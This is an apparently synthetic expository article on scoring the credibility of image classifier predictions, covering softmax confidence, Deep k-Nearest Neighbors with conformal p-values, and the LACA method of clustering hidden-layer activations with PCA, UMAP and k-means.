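# Scoring the credibility of a neural classifier's predictions by clustering its hidden-layer activations

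## What does a credibility score say that a classifier's own confidence does not?

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, most often images, into a fixed list of classes. It consists of a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. It learns its settings, called weights, from examples that people have labelled. With every answer, it gives a probability called the softmax confidence. This probability only compares the classes on the list with each other, so it can be close to 1 for an input that belongs to none of them.

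A credibility score is a second number between 0 and 1 that measures how well an input agrees with the labelled data used to build the classifier. An engineer can compute it for a finished classifier without retraining. One family of methods derives the score from the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the answer. These methods find the training examples that produced similar numbers in those layers and check which classes they belong to. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) searches for the most similar examples anew for each input. *Improving Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Classification by Exploiting Network Layer Information* (Lehmann, 2024) sorts the training examples into clusters beforehand, which makes the check much faster. Lehmann has in mind medical diagnosis and driver assistance, where a person could step in if a warning came in time.

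### One image through a small network

Papernot and McDaniel ran some of their tests on a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs are 28 by 28 grids of grey values from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first layer is convolutional, meaning it slides 64 filters across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the 8 by 8 pixels under it by its weights and adds up the products (in most such networks, negative results then become zero). Each filter stops at 14 by 14 positions, so the layer produces 14 × 14 × 64 = 12,544 numbers. A second layer applies 128 filters to those numbers in the same way and produces 3,200, a third produces 128, and the last produces ten, one for each digit.

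A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. Together they form an activation vector, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A handwritten 7 is a point in a space of 12,544 dimensions at one layer, a point in a space of 3,200 dimensions at a later one, and so on. Two images are near each other at a layer when their points are close together, but they may be far apart at the next layer.

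The ten numbers at the end are raw class scores, $z_1$ to $z_{10}$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_j$, and that largest value is the softmax confidence.

Lehmann gives the example of a classifier trained only on varieties of apple that is shown an orange. Suppose there are three varieties and the orange gets raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 403, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in the first variety is 403/407, or 99%. If every score were 10 lower, the orange would match all three varieties badly, but the confidence would still be 99%, because it depends only on the gaps between the scores. If the orange shares the colour or outline that distinguishes one variety from the others, the classifier will name that variety with near certainty. *Out-of-Distribution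 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a cat-and-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that a network's confidence generally approaches 1 as an input moves outward along a straight line. The theorem covers networks built from the usual parts, whose raw scores are linear functions of the input within each of many regions. The moving input eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the scores generally keep growing. But pixels have a maximum brightness, so real images cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence in this way, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) adds that many of the "far away"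 inputs in textbook diagrams are just magnified training examples, and it is doubtful whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as strange. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often a network gives a confident answer to an ordinary but unfamiliar photograph.

Softmax confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, but on harder data its values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap heavily. When Papernot and McDaniel tested their digit network on letters, its mean confidence was 33%. A network for house numbers averaged 52% on photographs of animals and objects. With ten classes, the minimum possible confidence is 10%, and on their regular test images the networks were almost always more than 80% confident. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images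 passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, whether the score was softmax confidence or a closely related measure.

### Three questions for one number

People want to learn at least three easily confused things from a credibility score: whether the input is like the training data, whether this particular prediction is right, and how often predictions with this score are right.

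An input's familiarity does not determine whether a classifier labels it correctly. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. They are familiar because they come from the same collection as the training data, but Li and colleagues found that classifiers are much less sure of them than of other ImageNet images. Scores based on that uncertainty barely separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones, ranking a pair with one of each correctly only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Lehmann describes a classifier trained only on whole apples that then receives a sliced one. He expects it to fail, but it could still name the right variety even though the slice is unfamiliar.

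A score is calibrated if it matches how often predictions with that score are right. Calibration describes groups of predictions, so it may not help with judging any single one. For example, if a classifier is right 90% of the time and every input gets a score of 0.9, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors.

In these methods, credibility mostly measures how familiar an input is. Lehmann uses it to express how closely an image resembles the training images. Papernot and McDaniel define it as how relevant the training set is to the prediction, and they compute a separate number for how likely the prediction is to be correct. Readers often take a credibility of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right, and the way credibility was originally evaluated makes this misreading more likely. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that credibility has no ground truth, since a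 data set gives each image's true label but not how credible a prediction for it should be. They therefore used reliability diagrams, which group test images by score and plot the share of correct predictions in each group. Ideally, about 85% of the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct. This tests calibration, which the definition of credibility does not imply, because an image can closely resemble training images of the wrong class. Softmax confidence at first appeared to do even better on these diagrams. Papernot and McDaniel defended credibility on the grounds that its scores spread over the whole range on difficult data, while softmax confidence stays mostly near the top.

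The different spread also affects how the averages compare. The letters had a mean confidence of 33% and a mean credibility of 6%, but if familiar images also score lower on credibility than on confidence, some of that gap is a difference of scale. The more useful comparison is how far each score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

Credibility has at least one other technical meaning. *Trust but Verify* (Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2020) defines it by robustness to changes in the input. Its method alters the image to improve its fit to the classes, penalizes the size of the alteration, and takes the credibilities from the point where further improvement no longer outweighs the penalty. The method uses no training data, so it cannot directly measure whether an input resembles that data.

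### Three sets of data

Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. To build and check a credibility score, one divides labelled in-distribution examples into sets with different purposes. The network learns its weights from the training set, which the methods also search for similar examples. The test set measures how well the finished system works on examples not used to build it.

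The credibility score compares a new input with a calibration set of ordinary images. Suppose that, at some layer, 40 of the 75 training images nearest to the input do not belong to the predicted class. Whether 40 is high depends on the usual count for ordinary images. The training images can't be used to find that count, because the network has already adapted to them and each one is its own nearest neighbour. Papernot and McDaniel therefore set aside 750 MNIST test images, left them out of the evaluation, and defined credibility as the share of these images that fit the training data no better than the new input does (a p-value). The method needs no out-of-distribution examples, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance what unusual inputs the network will receive.

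### Clusters, and the assumption about neighbours

A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Clusters are easiest to picture in two dimensions, as clumps of dots with emptier space between them. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plots test images of cats and automobiles this way, with one dot per image. Each image starts as 16 activations, which a standard technique reduces to two coordinates in a way meant to keep neighbours together. With an untrained network, the dots of the two classes are scattered among each other, but with a trained network they form two visible clumps, even though the technique doesn't use the labels. The clumps are still far from pure. In the trained plot, 78% of dots have a nearest neighbour of their own class, compared with about 62% in the untrained one.

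Clusters also do not always match classes. Lehmann found that the ImageNet class "baseball" splits into two clusters at a late layer, one with pictures of the ball and one with pictures of players.

Both the neighbour search and Lehmann's clusters assume that, at every layer, an in-distribution image lies close to training images of its own class. Lehmann states this assumption explicitly. Papernot and McDaniel reason backwards from the output. If the last layer classifies an image as a panda, the activations just before it must have been typical of pandas, and so must those at each earlier layer, down to the pixels. When a network mistakes a panda for a school bus, some layer must have moved the image from near the pandas to near the buses, and checking its neighbours at each layer should detect the change.

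The step from "typical of pandas" to "near pandas and not much else" is weak, because an image can have pixels typical of a panda and still be closer to many images of other animals or rocks than to images of other pandas.

### Why early layers mix classes

Each number in an early layer depends on only a small part of the image. In the MNIST network above, that part is a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in the first layer and 18 by 18 in the second. Only in the third layer can a number depend on the whole image. A small patch can show an edge, a colour or a texture, but different classes share all of these. In Lehmann's example of baseballs and soccer balls, the early layers arrange the images by background (black, white, grass) and the late layers by distinctive parts such as a glove or a piece of the ball. Training optimizes only the final output, so the classes have to be separable at the end but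 not earlier.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, measured this in four large image models. In early layers, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a simple visual property with it, such as warm colours or a similar density of edges, compared with 15.2% by chance. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the early neighbours were pictures with green backgrounds. The late neighbours in the classifiers were other dogs, often of the same breed, and not always on grass. Towards the output, neighbours shared fewer of these visual properties in the two models trained as classifiers, but not in the other two. In the late layers of DINOv2, which learned without class labels, the dog's neighbours were also other dogs. The fourth model, trained to predict the next pixel, grouped images by meaning in its middle layers but lost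 that grouping towards the output. Whether late layers group images by meaning therefore depends on what the network was trained to do, and training on class labels is not the only way to produce that grouping.

How late the classes separate depends on the data. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) passed 90,000 ImageNet pictures from 300 classes through the 152-layer network ResNet152 and measured what share of each picture's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. The share was 10% at layer 142 and rose to 72% over the last ten layers. Five other networks showed the same pattern, with almost no agreement for most of their depth and a steep rise near the end. On simple data such as MNIST, however, *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that the classes separate steadily from layer to layer. Even a single pair of classes can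 take many layers to separate. In *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, Majhi (2026) compared the overlap of cats and dogs in a 56-layer network with the overlap after shuffling the labels at random. The first statistically significant separation came in the second of the network's three main stages.

Taken literally, then, the assumption is false for most layers of a large network on varied photographs, but much closer to the truth for small networks on digits. Papernot and McDaniel had already found that the 75 nearest neighbours of ordinary images had the most different labels in the early layers and fewer towards the output. A score can still work under the weaker assumption that a familiar image's neighbours are about as mixed as those of other familiar images at the same layer. Comparison with a calibration set allows for this mixing in the score as a whole.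 One can also give the early layers less weight, or leave some of them out, which Lehmann found he could do without much loss in detection.

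## How did nearest-neighbour search first supply such a score?

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) changes only how a trained network chooses a class, using the labels of similar training examples instead of softmax. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (2025) names DkNN as a first example of judging a prediction by the network's intermediate activations. The statistics behind the score are about twenty years older than DkNN and come from work on a different kind of classifier.

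### From neighbours to a score

Papernot and McDaniel first run every training example through the network and store its activation vector at each layer, along with its label. For a new input $x$, they find the $k$ training examples at each layer whose vectors make the smallest angles with the vector of $x$. The labels of these neighbours at layer $\lambda$ form a list $\Omega_\lambda$.

The nonconformity of $x$ with a candidate label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all $l$ layers, that carry a different label:

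$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\right|$$

With four layers and $k = 75$, this number runs from 0, when all 300 neighbours have label $j$, to 300, when none do. Papernot and McDaniel also compute it for every calibration image, using the image's true label, which gives a list $A$ of ordinary scores. The p-value of label $j$ is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high:

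$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

The method predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports that p-value as the credibility. It also reports a "confidence", which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value and is unrelated to softmax confidence.

Suppose a digit classifier has two layers, $k$ is 5, and ten calibration images have nonconformity scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. A new image's neighbours have the labels 7, 7, 7, 1 and 9 at the first layer and 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 at the second.

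| Candidate label | Neighbours with this label | Nonconformity | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| any other digit | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is 7, with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9.

The credibility is well below 1 even though 7 is the clear majority label at both layers, because the formula counts every neighbour with a different label and then measures how unusual that count is. Lehmann's description of DkNN as giving a credibility close to 1 whenever the most common class is the same at every layer is therefore a simplification.

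The count treats all layers alike, so a wrong label in the first layer, where ordinary images have many, weighs as much as one in the last layer, where they have few. It also ignores distance, so an input unlike anything in the training data can score well if its nearest 75 examples happen to agree, even if they are all far away. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a later method of the same name that ignores the labels and flags an input if the distance to its $k$-th neighbour in a single space is unusually large.

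### Confidence and credibility

If the ten neighbours of another image carry ten different digits, every label has a nonconformity of 9. This is higher than any calibration score, so every p-value is 0. The credibility is therefore 0, but the confidence is 1 − 0, or 100%. High confidence means only that the other labels fit badly, and in this case the predicted label fits just as badly.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999) defined confidence and credibility in this form in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*. They used support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. For each new example, they trained the machine once with each possible label and measured how strange the example looked among the training examples, which gave a p-value for each label. If the two p-values are 1 and 0.05, confidence is 95% and credibility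 is 100%. If the larger one is 0.3 instead, confidence is still 95%, but credibility drops to 30% because the example looks somewhat strange under either label. They suggested rejecting predictions with low credibility, and rejecting more where mistakes are serious.

In one test by Saunders and colleagues, the machine had to tell the digit 8 from other digits and got 3 of 100 wrong. Its confidence in the three wrong predictions was between 95% and 99%, while their credibility was at most 4.6%. This is encouraging, but three errors are very few, and the paper doesn't list the credibility of the 97 correct predictions. Saunders and colleagues credit both measures to earlier work, including *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998), whose method they considered poor at making predictions.

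*Hedging predictions in machine learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2007) recommends trusting a prediction if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not below about 5%. For a digit classifier, low credibility suggests that the input is unusual, such as a letter or a digit in odd handwriting. In one example, the classifier took a 6 for a 4, with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. The paper also describes a nonconformity score that divides the distances to the nearest examples of the same class by the distances to the nearest examples of other classes. DkNN extended the idea to every layer of a deep network and replaced the distances with a count of the neighbours' labels.

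Retraining a deep network for every new image and every candidate label would take far too long, so Papernot and McDaniel used a variant called inductive conformal prediction, which keeps the network fixed and takes the scores for comparison from a separate calibration set.

They describe confidence as the likelihood that the prediction is correct, but the p-values don't support this reading. Suppose the confidence is 90% and the calibration set is large. If the prediction is wrong, the true label has a p-value of at most 0.1, which happens for no more than about 10% of ordinary images. That limits how often such errors occur among all ordinary images, but more than 10% of the predictions with this confidence could still be wrong. The limit also doesn't apply to images from another source.

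### What an ordinary image should score

It is tempting to expect a credibility near 1 for a perfectly ordinary image. The expected value is actually closer to 0.5.

To see why, suppose we rank the ten calibration images and one new image from the same source by how badly they fit their true labels. If no two scores are equal, the new image is equally likely to land in any of the eleven places, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. The number of calibration images that fit worse is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, so the p-value of the true label is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives the general result, which requires only that every ordering of the examples be equally likely.

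Most authors add 1 to both the count and the number of calibration examples so that the p-value is never 0, as in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026). Papernot and McDaniel do not, so with ten calibration images their formula gives one ordinary image in eleven a p-value of 0 for its true label. With 750 calibration images, the two formulas differ by at most 0.0013, so the choice hardly matters in their experiments.

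Ties matter more. DkNN's scores are whole numbers, and many easy images have no dissenting neighbours at all. Since a calibration image with an equal score counts as fitting at least as badly, every tie pushes the p-value up. The mean becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,P(\text{tie})$$

where $P(\text{tie})$ is the chance that a new image and a random calibration image have the same score. If 60% of images have unanimous neighbours and the rest never tie, this chance is 0.36 and the mean is 0.68. Choosing at random how to break each tie would bring the mean back to about 0.5, and Deng and Fu prove that with the conventional formula it makes the p-values exactly uniform.

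*Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference* (Lehmann and Ebner, 2022) later reported mean DkNN credibility on ordinary test images: 0.501 for house numbers, 0.526 for photographs of animals and vehicles, and 0.799 for MNIST digits. The first two are about what the argument predicts. (Credibility can be slightly higher than the true label's p-value because it is the largest p-value of any label.) If ties alone explain the MNIST result, two random digits have the same score about 60% of the time, which would happen if roughly 77% of the digits shared one score, presumably 0. The higher mean therefore probably reflects how easy the digits are, and is not evidence of better detection.

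The score of 0.4 in the worked example is not unusually low, because nearly half of ordinary images score below 0.5 when ties are rare. Only scores near the bottom of the scale are informative. An alarm set to go off at a credibility of 5% or less will flag at most about 5% of ordinary images, so an engineer can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. Deng and Fu point out that such guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets, so the rate for the set in use may be somewhat higher or lower.

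The false-alarm rate does not depend on the neighbours, since ranking softmax confidence among the calibration images in the same way would give the same control. The benefit of using neighbours has to come from lower scores for inputs that really are unfamiliar.

### The experiments of 2018

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). They chose $k = 75$ after trying a range of values. The calibration set had 750 images for MNIST and SVHN, and 850 for GTSRB because it has more classes. Classifying by nearest neighbours barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

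Credibility was bound to look worse than softmax confidence on the SVHN reliability diagrams. A perfectly calibrated score has an average equal to the classifier's accuracy, which was about 91%, but credibility is a p-value, and p-values average around 50% when ties are rare. Predictions with low credibility must therefore be correct at a much higher rate than their scores.

Papernot and McDaniel cite the wide spread of credibility on difficult data in their defence, but this spread is not evidence that the low scores belong to the difficult images. Difficult images make ties rarer, and p-values without ties spread evenly over the whole range on any ordinary data.

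A search for errors in the data gave more direct support. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where DkNN assigned high credibility to a label other than the official one. In MNIST they found, among others, a 4 labelled 9 and a digit that the writer had apparently corrected from 5 to 0. In SVHN they found a 5 labelled 1 and two images labelled with a neighbouring digit at the left edge of the picture. They found no such errors in GTSRB. The paper shows a selection of these images and gives no count, so it is unclear how often a confident disagreement was due to a bad label rather than a mistake by the classifier.

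For unfamiliar inputs, they used images from other data sets and also turned the regular test images by 45 degrees.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | animals and objects | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Papernot and McDaniel concluded that credibility is better calibrated than softmax on such inputs. Credibility is certainly lower than softmax confidence on these inputs, but it also averages only about 50% on ordinary house numbers. It fell by about 35 percentage points from there on the animals and objects, while softmax confidence fell from typical values above 80% to 52%. On the rotated house numbers, softmax confidence probably fell further than credibility. These averages also don't show how much the scores of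 familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

The remaining tests used adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, using the neighbours raised accuracy from 0.7% to 94.4% on MNIST, from 4.7% to 80.5% on SVHN and from 3.0% to 74.5% on GTSRB. Papernot and McDaniel attribute this to the early layers, where the altered images still had neighbours from their original class. Against the Basic Iterative Method, DkNN's accuracy was only 14% to 18%. They add that most altered traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, but this means little if a large share of unaltered signs did too.

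Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack designed against DkNN, which alters an image until its first-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class. The attack succeeded for 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images. They note that many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people or had come to look like the wrong digit. This was only one attack on one layer, and a more thorough attacker might succeed more often.

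Others have since used DkNN on data other than images. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) applied it to text and labelled the stored examples with the network's own predictions. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) used it in a system that chooses the direction of a radio beam, where a jammer could feed the classifier misleading signal strengths.

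### The price of keeping every example

Keeping the training examples lets a person inspect the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known ImageNet classifier labels "basketball". Earlier researchers had used the picture to illustrate racial bias. The ten nearest training images of the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours were white tennis players on green lawns. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the "basketball" prediction, but did not rule out that skin colour had too.

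The drawback is the amount of data. The small MNIST network produces 12,544 + 3,200 + 128 + 10 = 15,882 activations per image. For 60,000 training images, that makes about 953 million numbers, or 3.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. The images themselves take up only 47 megabytes.

The method also has to search the stored activations for each new image. An exact search compares the image with all 60,000 training images at each of the four layers, which takes one multiplication per stored number, or about 953 million. Classifying the image takes about 8.6 million, so the check takes roughly 110 times as much computation as the prediction. Both the storage and the search computation grow in proportion to the size of the training set.

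Papernot and McDaniel reduced the work of searching with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into bins so that similar vectors tend to share a bin. The method then compares the new image only with the candidates in its own bins. The result is approximate, and the method still has to store the training vectors. Lehmann and Ebner object that the list of candidates is usually still long and that the search has to run again at every layer for every input, so they replaced the search with clusters.

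## How are a network's activations sorted into clusters?

*Layer-Wise Activation Cluster Analysis of CNNs to Detect Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lehmann and Ebner, 2021) first described the clustering method LACA. LACA checks a new image by finding which cluster of training images it falls into at each layer. Most of the method comes from two earlier papers written for other purposes.

### Where the recipe came from

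In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) wanted to see the different kinds of image that a network assigns to the same class. The ImageNet class "bell pepper", for example, contains red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups, whole or cut open. For each class, they took the roughly 1,300 training images and recorded 4,096 activations per image at a layer near the output. They reduced these to 50 numbers and then to 2, and used k-means to divide the resulting map into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster centre and used the result as the starting point for a synthetic picture of that kind of image. For "grocery store", the pictures showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network's top label for some of the produce pictures was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery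 store" second, so even near the output, part of a class can resemble other classes more than its own.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses clustering to find poisoned training data. In one test, Chen and colleagues poisoned the data themselves by adding pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limits. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with such a sticker as a speed limit. It gives stickered stop signs and real speed limits the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. Chen and colleagues therefore took the activations of each class at the last hidden layer, reduced them to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means. On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned, this separated poisoned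 from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on the raw pixels.

Both papers clustered one class at a time, at a single late layer. LACA clusters all classes together, and at early layers too, which is harder. Chen and colleagues found that detection on MNIST improved when they used only the last hidden layer, and suspected that early layers mostly add noise.

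### One row per image

Like DkNN, LACA first runs all training images through the trained network and records their activations. It flattens the block of numbers that a convolutional layer produces for each image into one long row. For the first layer of Papernot and McDaniel's small MNIST network, this gives a table with 60,000 rows and 12,544 columns. All images must be the same size so that the rows have equal length.

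The next step normalises each column. If $A_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ for image $i$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that column, the new value is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Without normalisation, units that happen to produce large numbers would dominate every distance. But normalising also gives a unit that covers the nearly constant margin of a digit image as much weight as one that covers the centre. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for umap-learn, a software library that LACA's next stage can use, recommends normalising by default, but not when the columns have a meaningful relationship to each other, as latitude and longitude do. The activations of one filter at neighbouring positions arguably have such a relationship. Lehmann later compared several variants of the pipeline, but all of them normalise, so it is unclear how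 much normalising matters.

### From thousands of dimensions to two

k-means relies on distances, and distances become less useful as the number of dimensions grows, because near and far points end up at similar distances. Chen and colleagues reduced the dimensions for this reason, and LACA does the same in two stages.

The first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If two normalised units have a correlation of 0.9, their sum carries 95% of the variance and their difference 5%, so we can replace the two numbers with their sum and lose little. LACA keeps the first 50 directions, except in layers with fewer activations, such as the last layer of a ten-class network, which has only ten per image. PCA does not use the class labels. It keeps whatever varies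 most, which in an early layer may be the colour of the background.

The second stage reduces the 50 numbers to 2 with UMAP, a technique that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, designed to keep neighbours together even if the data lie on a curved surface. It first builds a network of connections between nearby points and then draws a map that matches the connections. Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020), in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, give the formulas. The connection from point $i$ to one of its nearest neighbours $j$ (15 by default) has the strength

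$$p_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j) - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ (a different quantity from the standard deviation above) adjusts the scale to how densely the points lie around $i$. If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 2, 3 and 4 and $\sigma_i$ is 1, the strengths are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. The strength from $j$ to $i$ can be different, so UMAP combines the two as if they were independent probabilities:

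$$p_{ij} = p_{j|i} + p_{i|j} - p_{j|i}\,p_{i|j}$$

With 0.37 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, the result is 0.68.

To draw the map, UMAP gives each pair of points on it a closeness $q_{ij}$, which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It then shifts the points to make the following sum small:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left[ p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}} \right]$$

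The first term is large when connected points lie far apart on the map, and the second is large when unconnected points lie close together. In practice, UMAP repeatedly pulls connected pairs together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

UMAP always gives a point's nearest neighbour a connection strength of 1, no matter how far away it is, so distances on the map are only loosely related to distances in the layer. umap-learn's *Using UMAP for Clustering* calls clustering such maps "somewhat controversial", partly because UMAP can split one cluster into several.

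### Choosing the number of clusters

k-means starts with $k$ cluster centres at random places on the map. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Someone has to choose $k$ beforehand.

Lehmann expects one cluster per class at the last layer, since training pushes the classes apart there. A slightly earlier layer may have more clusters than classes, as with the pictures of baseballs and baseball players. An early layer may have fewer, for example if balls from several sports form one cluster and players form another. LACA therefore tries every number of clusters $k$ from five below the number of classes to five above it, or 5 to 15 for ten classes. This range suits problems with about ten classes. With two classes, it would start at −3, which is impossible. With 1,000 classes, it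 would cover only 995 to 1,005, although the early layers might have far fewer clusters.

To choose among the candidates, LACA uses the silhouette score, which compares how close a point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. Let $a$ be the mean distance from a point to the other points in its cluster. For every other cluster, take the mean distance from the point to that cluster's members, and let $b$ be the smallest of these means. The point's silhouette is

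$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

or 0 if it is alone in its cluster. The score of the whole clustering is the average over all points. Values near 1 mean well-separated clusters, and negative values mean that points tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

For example, if five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 10, k-means with $k = 2$ puts the first three in one cluster and the last two in another.

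| Point | $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 0.78 |

The average is 0.80. With $k = 3$, the best split puts 8 and 10 each in its own cluster, where they score 0, and the average drops to 0.48. LACA would therefore choose two clusters.

Lehmann justifies the silhouette score by citing Chen and colleagues, who gave it only lukewarm support. They used it to judge whether a class had split into clean and poisoned images. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 whether clean or poisoned. Chen and colleagues considered the score workable and had little success with an alternative called the gap statistic. But they judged it best to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and check how the new network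 labels the removed images.

Later results were less favourable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) computed silhouettes for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained backdoor images. The two ranges overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the sets with backdoor images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that activations separate poorly when the attacker's mark is subtle, such as a single pixel, and that k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contain any poison. LACA has the same limitation. It uses the silhouette to choose the best of eleven candidates, but k-means will produce at least five clusters even if the points on the map form a single uniform cloud.

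### How many clusters each layer has

For the SVHN network, which has ten classes and four layers, Lehmann found 7 clusters at the first layer, 5 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the last. The network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, also had fewer clusters than classes in its early layers and about as many clusters as classes in its late ones. Two networks for larger photographs from ImageNet, one trained on ten kinds of object and the other on ten dog breeds, had 5 or 6 clusters in early layers and around 10 in late ones. Only the MNIST network had about 10 clusters at every layer.

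This fits the earlier finding that early layers mix classes, but less so on MNIST, where silhouette scores were already high at the first layer. The 12 clusters at SVHN's third layer could mean that some digits come in more than one visual type.

These counts are weak evidence, however. Five is the lowest number that LACA tries for ten classes, so the second SVHN layer may have had fewer clusters. The search also stops at 15, so the late counts could not have been far from ten. Even ten clusters could either match the ten classes or cut across all of them, and the only way to tell is to check the labels of the images in each cluster.

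### Do the alternatives work worse?

Lehmann compared the pipeline with variants that each changed one step. For every variant, he computed the silhouette at each chosen layer (four for MNIST and SVHN, six for CIFAR-10) and took the median.

| Variant | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACA's pipeline: flattening, PCA and UMAP, k-means | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.677 |
| Pooling before flattening | 0.721 | 0.561 | 0.657 |
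| PCA and parametric t-SNE | 0.432 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| PCA alone | 0.423 | 0.349 | 0.378 |
| DBSCAN instead of k-means | 0.699 | 0.535 | 0.319 |

Pooling made little difference. It merges each 2 by 2 patch of a filter's output into one number, so that small shifts of the image matter less.

t-SNE, the technique Nguyen and colleagues used, also draws a map from connections between neighbours. In its usual form, it provides no way to add new images to the map later, and LACA needs that. Lehmann therefore used a parametric version, in which a neural network learns to turn each image's numbers into a position on the map. Sainburg and colleagues explain that this version trains on separate batches of data and does not explicitly preserve relationships between points in different batches. Its poor result, hardly better than PCA alone, may say little about ordinary t-SNE.

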